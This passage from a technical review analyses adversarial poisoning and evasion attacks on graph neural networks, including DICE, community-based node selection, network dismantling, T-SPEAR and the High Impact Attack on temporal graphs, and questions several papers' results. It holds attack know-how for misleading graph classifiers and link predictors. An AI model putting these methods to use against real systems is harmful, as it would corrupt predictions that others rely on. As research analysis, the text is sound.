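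The dependence on one class also limits the attack. On Cora, it misled 96.5% of targets from other classes but none from the anchors' own class. Zhu's master's thesis, *Multifaceted Anchor Nodes Attack on Graph Neural Networks* (2024), proposes training several sets of anchors together with a small network that selects a set for each target. Zhu argues that a single set fails because many targets are too far from the anchors in the graph. That seems unlikely to be the main reason, since the attack links each anchor directly to the target. But several sets would still help if they belonged to different classes, because the attacker could then mislead targets that the first set cannot.

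In *GUAP* (2023), the attacker creates new nodes to act as the anchors and leaves all existing nodes and edges unchanged.

Zang and colleagues attack one target at a time, starting each attack from the original graph. Attacking many targets at once would turn the anchors into hubs. Under symmetric normalisation, if an anchor with 3 edges gained 1,000 more, each new edge would carry about 93% less weight than if the anchor had gained only one. An attacker with few accounts can therefore use low-degree nodes against a handful of targets, but those nodes won't stay low-degree if the attack covers a large part of the graph.

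## What does knowing the communities add?

Zang and colleagues found that an anchor node's class mattered far more than its degree. An attacker with only the edge list doesn't know any node's class, but can compute communities, and in many graphs the members of a community mostly share a label. The attacker can therefore use communities in place of the missing labels. Communities also distinguish a local hub, whose edges stay inside one community, from a bridge node with edges to several, which degree alone cannot do. But random edges already achieve most of what the missing labels would add, and in tests on GNNs, rules based on communities or betweenness have done little better than chance.

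### Edges within and across communities

In this example, x in the nine-node graph has the same feature as the left group, so a, b, c, d and x have 1 and the other four nodes have −1. Each node's label matches its feature. A model with one layer of averaging puts a node in the left class if the node's output is positive. Before any edge changes, the model classifies every node correctly. The table shows how single edge changes affect a and x.

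| Change | Output at a | Output at x |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.33 |
| Add a–f (across communities) | 0.6 | 0.33 |
| Add a–x (within the left community) | 1 | 0.5 |
| Add x–f (across communities) | 1 | 0 |
| Delete a–b (within the left community) | 1 | 0.33 |
| Delete d–x (within the left community) | 1 | 0 |

An edge from a to f moves a towards the wrong class, because f has the opposite feature. An edge from a to x has no effect on a and makes x harder to misclassify. Adding an edge from x to f brings x to the decision boundary, and a second change, such as deleting d–x, causes x to be misclassified. Misclassifying a takes five changes. The attacker can link a to all four nodes on the right, which brings it to the boundary at 0, and must then delete one of its original edges.

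The bridge node x is therefore the easiest target in the left community, because it already has a neighbour from the other side, but it is still a poor node to perturb. Reversing x's feature causes x to be misclassified, but d only falls from 1 to 0.6, and e moves from −0.6 to −1, further from being misclassified.

### Cutting edges inside and adding them outside

Waniek, Michalak and colleagues (2016), in *Hiding Individuals and Communities in a Social Network*, turned this pattern into a simple rule called DICE, for "Disconnect Internally, Connect Externally". They wanted to help a group avoid community detection, not to mislead a GNN. With a budget of b changes, the group's members cut d edges among themselves and then add b − d edges to outsiders, all chosen at random.

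The rule is meant to lower modularity, which is generally higher when more edges fall inside communities and fewer fall between them. In the nine-node graph, deleting a–b, which is inside a community, lowers the modularity of the original division from 0.426 to 0.423. Adding a–f, which joins two communities, lowers it much more, to 0.364.

Waniek and colleagues tested DICE against seven detection algorithms on terrorist networks, fragments of social networks and generated graphs. In each test they hid a community of median size and measured how widely its members were spread over the detected communities and how many outsiders shared those communities with them. DICE's success varied with the algorithm and was lowest against Infomap, which is based on random walks. The split between edge deletions and additions made little difference.

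Papers on GNNs usually run DICE with labels in place of communities, so the attacker deletes edges between nodes with the same label and adds edges between nodes with different labels. The split matters little here too, at least for a target whose d neighbours all share its label. After r deletions and k additions, its output under one layer of averaging is

$$\frac{d + 1 - r - k}{d + 1 - r + k}$$

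The sign depends only on the total number of changes, r + k. But deletions alone cannot mislead such a target, because deleting all its edges leaves only its own vector in the average. Additions also affect a second node on the other side, so they are the better choice in an untargeted attack.

This version needs the labels of all the nodes it touches. An attacker without them can run Louvain or Leiden and treat each community as a label. Structack's option of matching nodes from weakly connected communities uses the same idea. But the possible gain over random edges is small when a graph has many labels. In a large graph with seven equally common labels, a random added edge joins nodes with different labels 86% of the time. The figure is also 86% in the nine-node graph, where 19 of the 22 missing edges join nodes with different labels.

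Detected communities recover only part of the remaining 14%, because one label often covers several communities. If each of the seven labels covered four communities of equal size, a random edge between two different communities would join different labels 24 times out of 27, or 89% of the time.

Knowing the communities can add more when there are fewer labels, because a random pair of nodes is less likely to have different labels. The chance is 50% with two equally common labels and 67% with three. This may be part of the reason why matching dissimilar nodes helped Structack much more on Polblogs, which has two labels, than on Cora, which has seven.

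### Telling local hubs from bridge nodes

Guimerà and Amaral, in *Functional cartography of complex metabolic networks*, describe a node's role with two numbers. The within-community degree compares the number of edges a node has inside its own community, $\kappa_i$, with the average $\bar\kappa$ and standard deviation $\sigma_\kappa$ of that number over the community. The participation coefficient measures how evenly the node's edges are spread over communities:

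$$z_i = \frac{\kappa_i - \bar\kappa}{\sigma_\kappa}, \qquad P_i = 1 - \sum_s \left( \frac{\kappa_{is}}{k_i} \right)^2$$

Here $\kappa_{is}$ is the number of edges from node i to community s, and $k_i$ is the node's degree. P is 0 if all the node's edges go to one community and approaches 1 if they are spread evenly over many. A node with z of at least 2.5 counts as a hub, called "provincial" if P is at most 0.30 and "connector" if P is between 0.30 and 0.75.

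*Measuring Node Contribution to Community Structure with Modularity Vitality* (Magelinski, Bartulovic and Carley, 2020) combines the hub and bridge roles in one signed number. A node's modularity vitality is the graph's modularity minus its modularity after the node is removed, with the other nodes' communities unchanged. Nodes that strengthen the division into communities, such as local hubs, have positive values, and nodes that weaken it, such as bridges, have negative values. For a graph with m edges, n nodes and c communities, computing it for every node takes time proportional to m + nc, which is far less than betweenness needs.

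The table gives these measures for the nine-node graph with x in the left community.

| Node | Degree | Betweenness | Within-community degree z | Participation P | Modularity vitality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 2 | 16 | −1.84 | 0.5 | −0.074 |
| d | 4 | 15 | 1.22 | 0 | 0.071 |
| e | 4 | 15 | – | 0.375 | 0.006 |
| a, b, c | 3 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.033 |
| f, g, h | 3 | 0 | – | 0 | 0.083 |

(The right community has no z values because its four members have equally many inner edges, which makes the standard deviation zero.)

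Only x has a negative vitality. The sign is less reliable for e, which lies on 15 shortest paths and has an edge to the other community, yet scores slightly above zero because its three inner edges outweigh the outer one. The fixed thresholds of Guimerà and Amaral also don't suit a graph this small. A non-hub counts as a connector only if P exceeds 0.62, but with two communities P cannot exceed 0.5. The thresholds come from metabolic networks with 11 to 19 communities, where typically 80% of the nodes had no edges outside their own community. On a graph like that, P is zero for most nodes and can't be used to choose among them.

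The two roles suggest that an attacker would target bridge nodes and perturb local hubs. A local hub influences nodes that share a label, so one fixed feature change pushes them all in the same direction. An attacker who perturbs several hubs would want them in different communities so that their influence doesn't overlap. GC-RWCS already tends to spread its selected nodes this way without computing communities.

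### Removing the nodes between communities

Community-aware rankings have worked most clearly for breaking networks apart. *Fast Fragmentation of Networks Using Module-Based Attacks* (Requião da Cunha, González-Avella and Gonçalves, 2015) proposed one such method.

1. Detect communities.
2. List every node that has an edge to another community, in order of betweenness.
3. Remove the nodes in that order, skipping any node outside the largest connected piece and any whose edges to other communities have already gone.

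On the nine-node graph, the list is x, then e. Removing x cuts the only connection, so the attack skips e and stops after one removal.

Requião da Cunha and colleagues compared this with removal by betweenness alone on ten real networks, ranking the nodes only once for each method. In the power grid of the western United States, which has 4,941 nodes, removing 142 nodes left no connected piece larger than about 210 nodes. Removing the same number by betweenness or degree left more than 4,000 nodes connected. The advantage grew steeply with modularity, except in a highly modular Facebook network where the bridge nodes were also the hubs, so both methods removed the same three nodes first.

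The comparison favours the new method in two ways. For each network, Requião da Cunha and colleagues report the best result from 20 partitions, ten from Louvain and ten from Infomap. They also did not recalculate betweenness after each removal, and they expected recalculation to narrow the gap. Requião da Cunha and Gonçalves (2016), in *Performance of attack strategies on modular networks*, tested the effect of recalculation on generated networks of 1,000 nodes. On highly modular networks, the module-based attack did about as well as recalculated betweenness and was much faster, but it came out ahead only on a score that divides by running time. *A comparative analysis of approaches to network-dismantling* found that a community-based attack never significantly beat the best method in its tests, whatever the modularity.

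Magelinski and colleagues removed nodes in order of modularity vitality, most negative first. They scored each method by the size of the largest connected piece, as a share of the original graph, averaged over the removals, so lower is better. On Pennsylvania's road network of about 1.1 million intersections, vitality scored 0.013 and degree 0.122. Removing 1.6% of the nodes left the largest piece with under 1% of the intersections. A simpler measure, which weights edges inside and outside the community differently, did nearly as well at 0.015.

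The order reversed on a network of 7.5 million Twitter users, where vitality scored 0.430 and degree 0.022. Most users with very many contacts were well inside a community and had positive vitality, so the bridge-first attack removed them last. The Twitter result is more relevant because the graphs that GNNs classify are more like social networks than road networks.

The module-based attack's successes on power grids and roads don't carry over to a GNN. The attack removes edges between communities, the same edges DICE would add. Under homophily, removing them tends to improve a GNN's predictions, as deleting x from the nine-node graph did.

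### Attacks on GNNs that detect communities

Some GNNs predict communities instead of labels, so tests on them show directly whether bridge nodes matter to a graph learner. *Community detection robustness of graph neural networks* (Goel, Moriano and colleagues, 2025) tests six of these models. The GCN, the GAT and GraphSAGE, which averages over a random sample of neighbours, learn from known communities. MinCut, DiffPool and DMoN learn to divide the graph without known communities, and DMoN does so by maximising modularity.

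Goel and colleagues removed edges at 10% to 70% of the nodes in generated graphs of 1,000 nodes. They chose the nodes either at random or with a probability that rose with betweenness rank, and averaged the results over 50 realisations of each setting. They scored the detected communities from 0 to 1 by their similarity to the true ones. The table gives the average fall in that score from one step of removal to the next, over graphs with strong and weak communities.

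| Model | Random nodes | High-betweenness nodes |
|---|---|---|
| GCN | 8.18% | 7.93% |
| GAT | 6.02% | 5.81% |
| GraphSAGE | 5.97% | 5.73% |
| MinCut | 4.08% | 4.04% |
| DiffPool | 1.93% | 1.92% |
| DMoN | 3.58% | 3.54% |

By this measure, random removal did very slightly more damage to all six models. The total drops in score were about as close. On graphs with strong communities, DMoN's score dropped from 0.82 to 0.44 under random removal and from 0.80 to 0.43 under targeted removal, while MinCut's dropped from 0.54 to 0.21 and from 0.52 to 0.20, respectively. Depending on the strength of the communities, the GAT lost 76% to 83% of its score under random removal and 81% to 85% under targeted removal, and GraphSAGE lost 70% to 79% and 73% to 80%, respectively. The GCN's score fell from 0.88 to 0.18 under targeted removal. The clearest gap was on graphs with weak communities, where DiffPool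 scored 0.25 after random removal and 0.16 after targeted removal.

The test was poorly suited to finding a difference. If the chance of choosing a node is proportional to its rank, the top node is only about twice as likely to be chosen as an average one. Two sets that each contain 70% of the nodes must have at least 40% of the nodes in common. A budget this large is also far larger than an attacker could hide. A sharper test would compare removing a small number of edges at the top-ranked nodes with removing the same number at random nodes.

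In *Attacking and Securing Community Detection*, Niu, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied a more realistic attack, in which a set of people rewires edges near themselves so that a detector no longer groups them together. Each community's set consists of its five highest-degree nodes and five random ones. Niu and colleagues report results for the whole set of target nodes, so the results don't show whether hubs are harder to hide than other members.

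The attacker trains a GCN as a surrogate detector and uses its gradients to choose which edges near the targets to change, with one change per target. The table shows results on DBLP, a graph of 5,304 co-authors. "Spread" and "cover" are the two measures that Waniek and colleagues devised, in percent: how widely the targets are scattered over the detected communities, and what share of the outsiders are in communities with them. Higher values mean better hiding. (Read literally, the 2016 formula for cover always gives 100%, so Niu and colleagues count only communities that contain a target.)

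| Attack | Spread, one step from targets | Cover, one step | Spread, up to three steps | Cover, up to three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.61 | 34.11 | 3.61 | 34.11 |
| Random changes | 4.45 | 35.45 | 5.37 | 43.35 |
| DICE | 4.23 | 36.22 | 5.41 | 42.77 |
| Gradient-based | 6.06 | 44.89 | 8.36 | 63.42 |

DICE did no better than random changes, ahead on one measure and behind on the other in each setting. On Cora and a graph of Amazon products, it changed neither measure. With so few changes, knowing whether an edge lies within a community or between two helps little unless the attacker also knows which boundary edges matter.

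Niu and colleagues' defence does the opposite of DICE, adding edges between similar nodes and deleting edges between dissimilar ones. It does this by lowering the Rayleigh quotient, which is the sum of squared feature differences across all edges divided by the sum of squared features. On DBLP, the defence brought spread back to 3.58 and cover to 35.67, close to their values without an attack. When the attacker planned for the defence, spread was 4.54 and cover was 41.02.

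The nine-node graph shows a drawback of such a defence. With the features used above, only x–e joins nodes with different values, and the quotient is 4/9. Adding a–f raises it to 8/9. Deleting either edge brings it back to 4/9, so the formula cannot distinguish an attacker's edge from a genuine bridge.

Rules based on centrality have a mixed record at hiding a single node. In *The Right to Hide* (2025), a degree rule succeeded for 76% of nodes in a small social network of karate club members and a betweenness rule for 81%, compared with 48% for random changes. On a network of associated words, with the same relative budget, degree succeeded for only 30% and betweenness for 46%, compared with 43% for random changes. A method that optimised the changes reached 95% on the club network and 82% on the word network. The margins of error are wide, at up to 21 points on the club network and about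 12 on the word network.

### When communities mislead the attacker

Communities are a good substitute for labels only where the two match. *On the Impact of Communities on Semi-supervised Classification Using Graph Neural Networks* (2020) discusses the hypothesis that this match is the main reason GNNs classify nodes so well. Where a community contains several labels, message passing gives its members similar vectors regardless of label, so the model already makes mistakes there. An attacker who treats the community as one label will delete edges between nodes with different labels, which helps the model, and may add edges between nodes that share a label.

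*Graph as a feature* (2024) measures a node's homophily as the share of its neighbours with the same label, and a graph's homophily as the average over all nodes. In the example above, x scores 0.5, e scores 0.75 and the rest score 1, for an average of 0.92. In a heterophilous graph the average is low. Suppose a dating site's users are labelled by sex, its messages mostly run between men and women, and its communities are towns. Each town contains both sexes, so knowing that two people live in different towns doesn't help predict whether their labels differ. Even the version of DICE that uses true labels would fail on this graph, because the edges it adds between men and women would follow the existing pattern.

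Detection algorithms can also give different partitions of the same graph. *Complex networks vulnerability to module-based attacks* (2015), which describes an earlier version of the module-based attack by the same three researchers, reports that five algorithms agreed on more than 90% of memberships. The disagreements are likely to concentrate at the boundary, where the bridge nodes are. In the nine-node graph, Louvain can put x, the easiest target, in either community with equal modularity. If it puts x on the left, DICE might delete d–x and add x–f, which moves x from 0.33 to −0.33 and misleads the model. If it puts x on the right, DICE might use the same budget to delete x–e and add x–a, which moves x to 1, the most secure a node can be.

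Requião da Cunha and colleagues could keep the best of their 20 partitions because anyone with the graph can measure how badly an attack has broken it up. An attacker who cannot query the victim model cannot measure how many wrong predictions an attack causes, and so must choose a partition without knowing which works best. Running the detection several times still helps, because a node that changes communities between runs probably has neighbours in more than one and would be an easy target. The attacker would then need other evidence, such as features, to decide which community the node belongs to.

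*Evading Overlapping Community Detection via Proxy Node Injection* (Loi, Silvestri and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a node can hide its community membership by linking itself to a handful of new nodes with random edges among them. This usually worked when each node belonged to exactly one community, and it matched or beat a trained attack on most of the graphs tested, with a power grid as the exception. It mostly failed when the detector allowed overlapping communities, because the target could join the new group without leaving the old one.

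## How are degree growth, betweenness and communities combined on graphs that change over time?

In graphs of payments, messages and page edits, edges arrive one at a time, and a node that was a hub last year may be inactive now. The High Impact Attack (HIA) from Jeon and colleagues therefore scores each node by adding up measures of how fast it gains edges, its betweenness and its position in its community, then uses the score to choose which nodes to perturb. HIA lowered link-prediction scores by 35.55% on average, compared with 14.69% for random changes, and beat random node selection on all five datasets. But perturbing only fast-growing nodes or only bridge nodes worked about as well as using the combined score, and it is unclear from the published description how that score determines which edges change.

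### Temporal graphs, memory and mean reciprocal rank

A temporal graph is a list of interactions (u, v, t), each meaning that nodes u and v interacted at time t. Some models process this list in order. Others divide time into periods and process one static graph, called a snapshot, for each period. A temporal GNN gives every node a vector that changes over time, and is usually used to predict links at a given time.

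The Temporal Graph Network (TGN) keeps a "memory" vector for each node. When u and v interact, TGN updates u's memory with a message built from both memories, the time since u's last interaction and any features of the edge, and updates v's memory the same way. To score a possible link, it combines each node's memory with information from its past neighbours, weighted by attention. JODIE also updates stored node vectors after each interaction, TGAT uses attention over past neighbours without a memory, and DySAT applies attention to snapshots of the graph.

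A fake interaction can do harm by altering the memories of two nodes, which their neighbours then draw on. It can also do harm as a training example, because the model learns to give high scores to pairs that interacted and low scores to randomly drawn pairs. Deleting a real interaction removes both a memory update and a correct training example.

The standard score is mean reciprocal rank (MRR). The model ranks each true edge in the test period among 100 random false ones, and the edge's score is 1 divided by its rank. If three true edges rank 1st, 2nd and 10th, the MRR is (1 + 0.5 + 0.1)/3 = 0.53, or 53%. Random guessing gives about 5%, which limits how far an attack can lower the score. JODIE scores only 9.25% on the LastFM dataset before any attack, so reducing it to random guessing would lower its score by about 44%.

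### Adding the least likely interactions

Before HIA, attacks on temporal graphs mostly chose edges or moments, not nodes. *Spear and Shield* (Lee, Lee and Shin, 2023) introduces T-SPEAR, which inserts interactions that a model would rate least likely. The attacker trains a TGN as a surrogate and then processes the graph in batches.

1. Score every pair of nodes that were active in the previous batch.
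2. Match these nodes one to one so that the total score is as low as possible, using the same Hungarian algorithm as Structack.
3. If one matching doesn't give enough edges, repeat it without the pairs already matched.
4. Keep the lowest-scoring edges that fit the budget and give them times drawn from the distribution of real interaction times.

The matching spreads the damage across more nodes. When Lee and colleagues took only the lowest-scoring pairs, the same few nodes appeared repeatedly. They found that this corrupts information about those nodes but may do little to link prediction overall, and the sudden jump in degree is easy to notice. Unlike the matching, HIA concentrates its changes on a small set of important nodes.

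With fake edges equal to 30% of the real ones, T-SPEAR lowered MRR by 18.9% on average over four datasets and four models. Random insertion lowered it by 14.7%, and connecting low-degree nodes lowered it by 16.3%. The low-degree rule from static graphs therefore still helps a little on graphs that change over time, compared with random insertion.

T-SPEAR's lead over random insertion may depend on which time periods receive the fake edges. Lee and colleagues inserted them into the training, validation and test periods, though they computed the final score on real edges only. *LoReTTA* (Pal, Bachina and colleagues, 2025) poisoned only the training period, which is all that many attackers could reach. TGN's scores under T-SPEAR and random insertion were then within half a point of each other on all four datasets. On Wikipedia both attacks left TGN at 69.8%, while in the earlier paper T-SPEAR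 had lowered it to 60.0% and random insertion to 66.0%. The likely reason is that fake interactions in the test period keep corrupting the memories the model uses then.

Other attacks use gradients. TGA greedily picks the edge changes with the largest gradients across the snapshots, and TD-PGD adjusts many changes at once under a limit that preserves the graph's normal pace of change. Both require full access to the model. *Exploiting Temporal Importance for Adversarial Attacks on Dynamic Graphs*, a 2026 workshop paper by Budi and Amagasa, added a weight that favours early snapshots, on the theory that an early change passes through more of the model's updates. In a test on emails among 167 employees of a manufacturer, its attack used fifty edge changes and lowered the AUC, the chance that the model ranks a real link above a false one, by 60.1%. TGA lowered it by 19.3% and random changes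 by 9.6%.

The best time to attack depends on the graph and the model. On a large Reddit graph, the gradients favoured late snapshots, and Budi and Amagasa's early weighting made the attack weaker. They conclude that gradient-based attacks beat simple rules by 20 to 50 points in every setting. That can hardly be true of one Reddit test, where the two attacks lowered AUC by only 3.2% and 6.5%. Still, the email result shows how much an attacker gains from knowing the model and the links to be predicted. Fifty changes were about 0.2% of the email graph's edges.

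### Degree growth as a measure of importance

The degree growth of a node v is the number of edges it gained in a recent time window, divided by the length of the window:

$$\Delta d_v(t) = \frac{d_v(t) - d_v(t - \Delta t)}{\Delta t}$$

Jeon and colleagues argue that plain degree favours "legacy" hubs, which gathered their edges long ago and may no longer matter. This concern is reasonable in link prediction, where a corrupted memory only does harm if the model uses it for a later prediction. A node that is gaining edges quickly will probably take part in many later links.

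But frequent interactions also overwrite the memory. Suppose, as a simplification, that each new interaction keeps 80% of a node's old memory. After r further real interactions, the weight of a fake one has shrunk to $0.8^r$. If the model makes a prediction about the node before each of its next R interactions, the fake one's total weight in those predictions is

$$\frac{1 - 0.8^R}{1 - 0.8}$$

This is 1.8 for a node with two more interactions, 4.5 for one with ten and 4.9 for one with twenty, and it never exceeds 5. A busier node is still a better choice, but ten times the activity brings less than three times the harm. A trained TGN learns how much memory to keep, so the real numbers will differ.

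*MemFreezing* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack designed around this fading effect. It injects fake nodes or edges that push node memories into a stable state, so that later interactions hardly change them. The affected nodes then pass the frozen state on to their neighbours. The attacker doesn't need to know how the graph will develop afterwards.

Growth also overlaps with degree because it counts new edges in absolute terms. A hub that goes from 1,000 edges to 1,010 has higher growth than a node that goes from one edge to six. Jeon and colleagues do not report how often the two measures select the same nodes.

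### How the High Impact Attack works

HIA is an untargeted poisoning attack, so it has perturbed nodes but no particular target nodes. The attacker works in six steps.

1. Train a TGN as a surrogate on the clean training graph. For any two nodes at any time, it estimates the likelihood $\hat y_{uvt}$ that they interact. A small extra network also turns each node's vector into an importance score $\hat s_v(t)$.
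2. Divide the nodes into communities with the Leiden algorithm.
3. Score every node by its growth, its betweenness $C_B(v)$ and the number of its edges inside its own community, $d_v^{\text{intra}}$:

$$\text{Impact}(v) = 0.5\,\Delta d_v(t) + 0.3\,C_B(v) + 0.2\,d_v^{\text{intra}}$$

4. Assign 60% of the budget to nodes that grow quickly within their communities and 40% to bridge nodes between communities, giving priority to nodes with high Impact.
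5. Delete existing edges that the surrogate considers very likely and that touch an important node. "Very likely" means a likelihood above the 85th percentile of all existing edges.
6. Insert edges that the surrogate considers very unlikely, with a likelihood below the 10th percentile of a sample of unlinked pairs.

The deletions remove the regular patterns that the victim model would learn from, and the insertions add false ones. Jeon and colleagues chose the weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in preliminary tests that they don't show.

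### Results on five datasets

Jeon and colleagues tested HIA on records of Wikipedia (WIKI), Reddit, online courses (MOOC), LastFM and a Bitcoin trust network, which range from 35,000 to 1.3 million edges. They attacked TGN, JODIE, DySAT and TGAT with a budget of 30% of the edges and averaged each result over five random seeds. On WIKI, the budget comes to about 33,000 changes if it covers only the training period.

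The table gives the loss in MRR as a percentage of the score without an attack, averaged over the four models. "Preference" is a rule that targets high-degree nodes.

| Dataset | Random | Preference | T-SPEAR | HIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WIKI | 15.8 | 26.0 | 33.2 | 52.4 |
| Reddit | 22.1 | 15.9 | 24.7 | 29.1 |
| MOOC | 13.0 | 12.9 | 21.9 | 36.7 |
| LastFM | 9.5 | 13.3 | 20.9 | 30.0 |
| Bitcoin | 12.9 | 16.7 | 17.7 | 29.5 |
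| Average | 14.69 | 16.95 | 23.70 | 35.55 |

The attacked model scored lowest under HIA in all 20 combinations of dataset and model. The average loss was 35.55%, although the paper's abstract gives this figure as "up to" 35.55%. The largest single loss was 65%, for JODIE on WIKI. High-degree targeting was only slightly better than chance overall and worse than chance on Reddit.

HIA's advantage over random changes varies a lot. On WIKI, HIA did more than three times as much damage. On Reddit, it did about a third more, and the gap was small when the target was TGN. There, MRR was 51.27% after random changes and 49.54% after HIA, with a spread of 1.4 to 1.8 points between seeds.

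Jeon and colleagues also seem to have reused some baseline scores from Lee and colleagues' earlier paper instead of running the attacks again. For the five attacks that both papers cover, almost all of their scores for TGN on Wikipedia and MOOC match the earlier ones to the decimal. Their scores for JODIE on Reddit, both clean and under these five attacks, equal the earlier paper's scores for JODIE on MOOC, a different dataset. The earlier attacks poisoned all three periods, while HIA poisons only training data, so the table compares attacks under different conditions. This may well understate HIA's lead on Wikipedia, since T-SPEAR was weaker there when Pal and colleagues restricted it to the training period.

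The exceptions are the random baselines on WIKI. Lee and colleagues reported 66.0 ± 0.6 for TGN and 36.3 ± 3.4 for JODIE, whereas Jeon and colleagues give 72.0 ± 0.6 and 46.3 ± 3.4. The higher averages, with identical spreads, make random changes look weaker. Using the earlier values would raise the average loss from random changes from 14.7% to 15.9%, which would change the overall comparison little.

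### Which parts of HIA matter?

Jeon and colleagues removed or replaced parts of HIA one at a time in attacks on TGN with the WIKI data. A lower MRR means a stronger attack.

| Variant | MRR (%) |
|---|---|
| No attack | 80.5 |
| Full HIA | 46.31 |
| Budget only for fast-growing nodes | 46.83 |
| Budget only for bridge nodes | 47.90 |
| Without community detection | 50.12 |
| Deletions only | 50.88 |
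| Insertions only | 52.45 |
| Random node selection | 55.93 |
| Selection by degree | 63.39 |

The mixture of growing and bridge nodes beat growing nodes alone by 0.5 points and bridge nodes alone by 1.6, but full HIA varied by ±2.1 points over the five seeds, so both gaps could easily be chance. Jeon and colleagues also describe the 60/40 split as "empirically optimized", and tuning it would probably produce a small lead even if the split didn't matter. They nevertheless conclude that the combination is critical to the attack.

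Leaving out communities weakened the attack by 3.8 points, which is more likely to be a real effect. The cause is hard to identify because the attack uses communities twice, in the Impact score and in the definitions of growing nodes and bridge nodes. The test covers only one dataset and one victim model.

Selecting nodes by degree was more than seven points worse than selecting them at random. Jeon and colleagues attribute this to WIKI's old hubs, which are so saturated that a few more changes make little difference. They repeated the comparison on the other datasets, again attacking TGN. The table shows these results beside those for the purely random edge changes in their main experiment.

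| Dataset | No attack | Random edges, main experiment | HIA with random nodes | HIA with high-degree nodes | Full HIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WIKI | 80.5 | 72.0 | 55.93 | 63.39 | 46.31 |
| Reddit | 72.61 | 51.27 | 68.31 | 71.76 | 49.54 |
| MOOC | 61.8 | 55.4 | 46.71 | 42.18 | 38.04 |
| LastFM | 26.73 | 24.24 | 23.02 | 16.21 | 18.58 |
| Bitcoin | 29.31 | 25.80 | 26.91 | 26.62 | 20.14 |

On LastFM, selecting nodes by degree beat full HIA by 2.4 points, although Jeon and colleagues write that their score consistently outperforms rules of this kind. Selecting by degree also beat random selection on MOOC and, barely, on Bitcoin.

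The two random columns are difficult to reconcile. If the ablation randomizes only the choice of nodes and keeps the surrogate's choice of edges, it should do at least as much damage as purely random edges. It does on WIKI, MOOC and LastFM, but on Reddit purely random edges lowered the MRR by 21 points and the version with random nodes by only 4. Either the surrogate's edges are much less harmful than random ones on Reddit, or the two experiments differ in some way that the paper doesn't describe. HIA's lead on Reddit, where it scores 49.54%, is under 2 points over purely random edges and almost 19 over random node selection.

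The results for degree agree better with independent evidence. The attack in Pal and colleagues deletes edges that score highly on some measure and replaces each with a new edge between recently active nodes, while keeping every node's degree about the same. They tried 16 ways of choosing the deletions, including degree and random choice. Against TGN on Wikipedia, deleting by degree left an MRR of 66.2% and deleting at random left 62.1%, so degree was again less damaging than random choice. Degree was more damaging on MOOC (20.1% against 29.1%), as in HIA's ablation, and much more damaging on the Enron emails (12.3% against 27.5%). On a student message network the two were equal.

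Some of Pal and colleagues' other rules select times instead of nodes. They compute a version of PageRank that follows only time-ordered paths, and delete edges at the times the ranking shifts most. The best of these rules left TGN at 54.1% on Wikipedia, eight points below random deletion, but on Enron it did worse than degree. No single measure worked best on every temporal graph.

### Does the Impact score decide which edges change?

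The three terms of the Impact score have different units, so the weights mean little unless the attacker puts the terms on a common scale. Jeon and colleagues do not specify how to scale them. On the nine-node graph, suppose g's three edges are all new and the time window has length 1. Node g then has a growth of 3, and its neighbours e, f and h each have a growth of 1. With x in the left community, the scores are as follows.

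| Node | Growth | Betweenness | Edges inside community | Impact, raw values | Impact, each term divided by its maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| g | 3 | 0 | 3 | 2.1 | 0.65 |
| e | 1 | 15 | 3 | 5.6 | 0.60 |
| d | 0 | 15 | 4 | 5.3 | 0.48 |
| x | 0 | 16 | 1 | 5.0 | 0.35 |
| f, h | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1.1 | 0.32 |
| a, b, c | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.15 |

With raw values, betweenness determines the order of the top nodes, and g ranks fourth. After scaling, g ranks first and the bridge node x drops to fourth. An attacker who can perturb only one node would therefore choose e using the raw values and g using the scaled ones.

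The imbalance would be far greater on a real graph. WIKI's timestamps span 2.7 million units, which suggests they cover about a month in seconds. A node that gains 100 edges in a day then grows by about 0.001 edges per second, while raw betweenness in a graph of 9,000 nodes can reach the millions. Without scaling, Impact would in effect rank nodes by betweenness, despite the 0.5 weight on growth. An implementation almost certainly needs some scaling, but different scaling methods would select different nodes.

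A second problem with betweenness on temporal graphs is that it can count paths that information could not follow in time. Suppose x interacts with e on Monday and with d on Tuesday. Information from e can pass through x to d, but information from d reaches x too late to pass to e. The formula in Jeon and colleagues counts ordinary shortest paths and ignores this order. Yet they criticise earlier attacks for relying on static measures such as betweenness, which they say fail when influence changes over time.

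Impact is also missing from the rules that select edges. The deletion rule requires at least one end of the edge to have a high $\hat s_v(t)$, the surrogate's own importance score. Jeon and colleagues don't explain how they train the network that produces this score, and link prediction provides no labels for node importance. The insertion formula has no condition on nodes. The text describes nodes with high Impact as filling the budget first, so the code may combine the rules, but the two formulas alone don't use growth, betweenness or communities.

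The thresholds also conflict with the budget. Only 15% of existing edges can lie above the 85th percentile, so an attacker can delete at most 15% of edges, though the budget allows 30%. The "deletions only" variant must therefore have left half its budget unused or relaxed the threshold. If it left half unused, its result of 50.88% means deletions do more harm per edge than insertions. Insertions, by contrast, have too many candidates. WIKI has up to 40 million unlinked pairs, and a tenth of them is over a hundred times the whole budget, so the published rule doesn't determine which of these pairs the attacker links.

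### Would a defender notice?

Jeon and colleagues measured stealth on WIKI with two statistics but gave no formula for either. The first, how far the attack shifts the graph's structure, was 0.014 for HIA, 0.012 for random changes, 0.019 for a degree-based rule and 0.025 for T-SPEAR. The second, the rate of temporal consistency violations, was 0.4% for HIA, 1.3% for T-SPEAR and zero for the random and degree-based attacks.

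The average shift can be low even when single nodes change a lot. If all 33,000 changes on WIKI involved the top 1% of its nodes, each of those 90 nodes would take part in about 370 changes. T-SPEAR limits the number of fake edges per node to avoid such large changes, but HIA has no stated limit. A 30% budget is also six times the one Hussain and colleagues used in their main tests on static graphs, and a simple statistical test would have detected their attack even at that smaller budget.

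HIA's reported running times are doubtful evidence of its efficiency because they probably include other work, such as running the victim model. On WIKI, HIA took 12 seconds when the victim was TGN and 43 when it was TGAT. The victim's architecture shouldn't affect the time needed to generate the attack, since the attacker doesn't know the victim and always trains a TGN as the surrogate. Random changes, which require almost no computation, took 73 seconds for TGAT.

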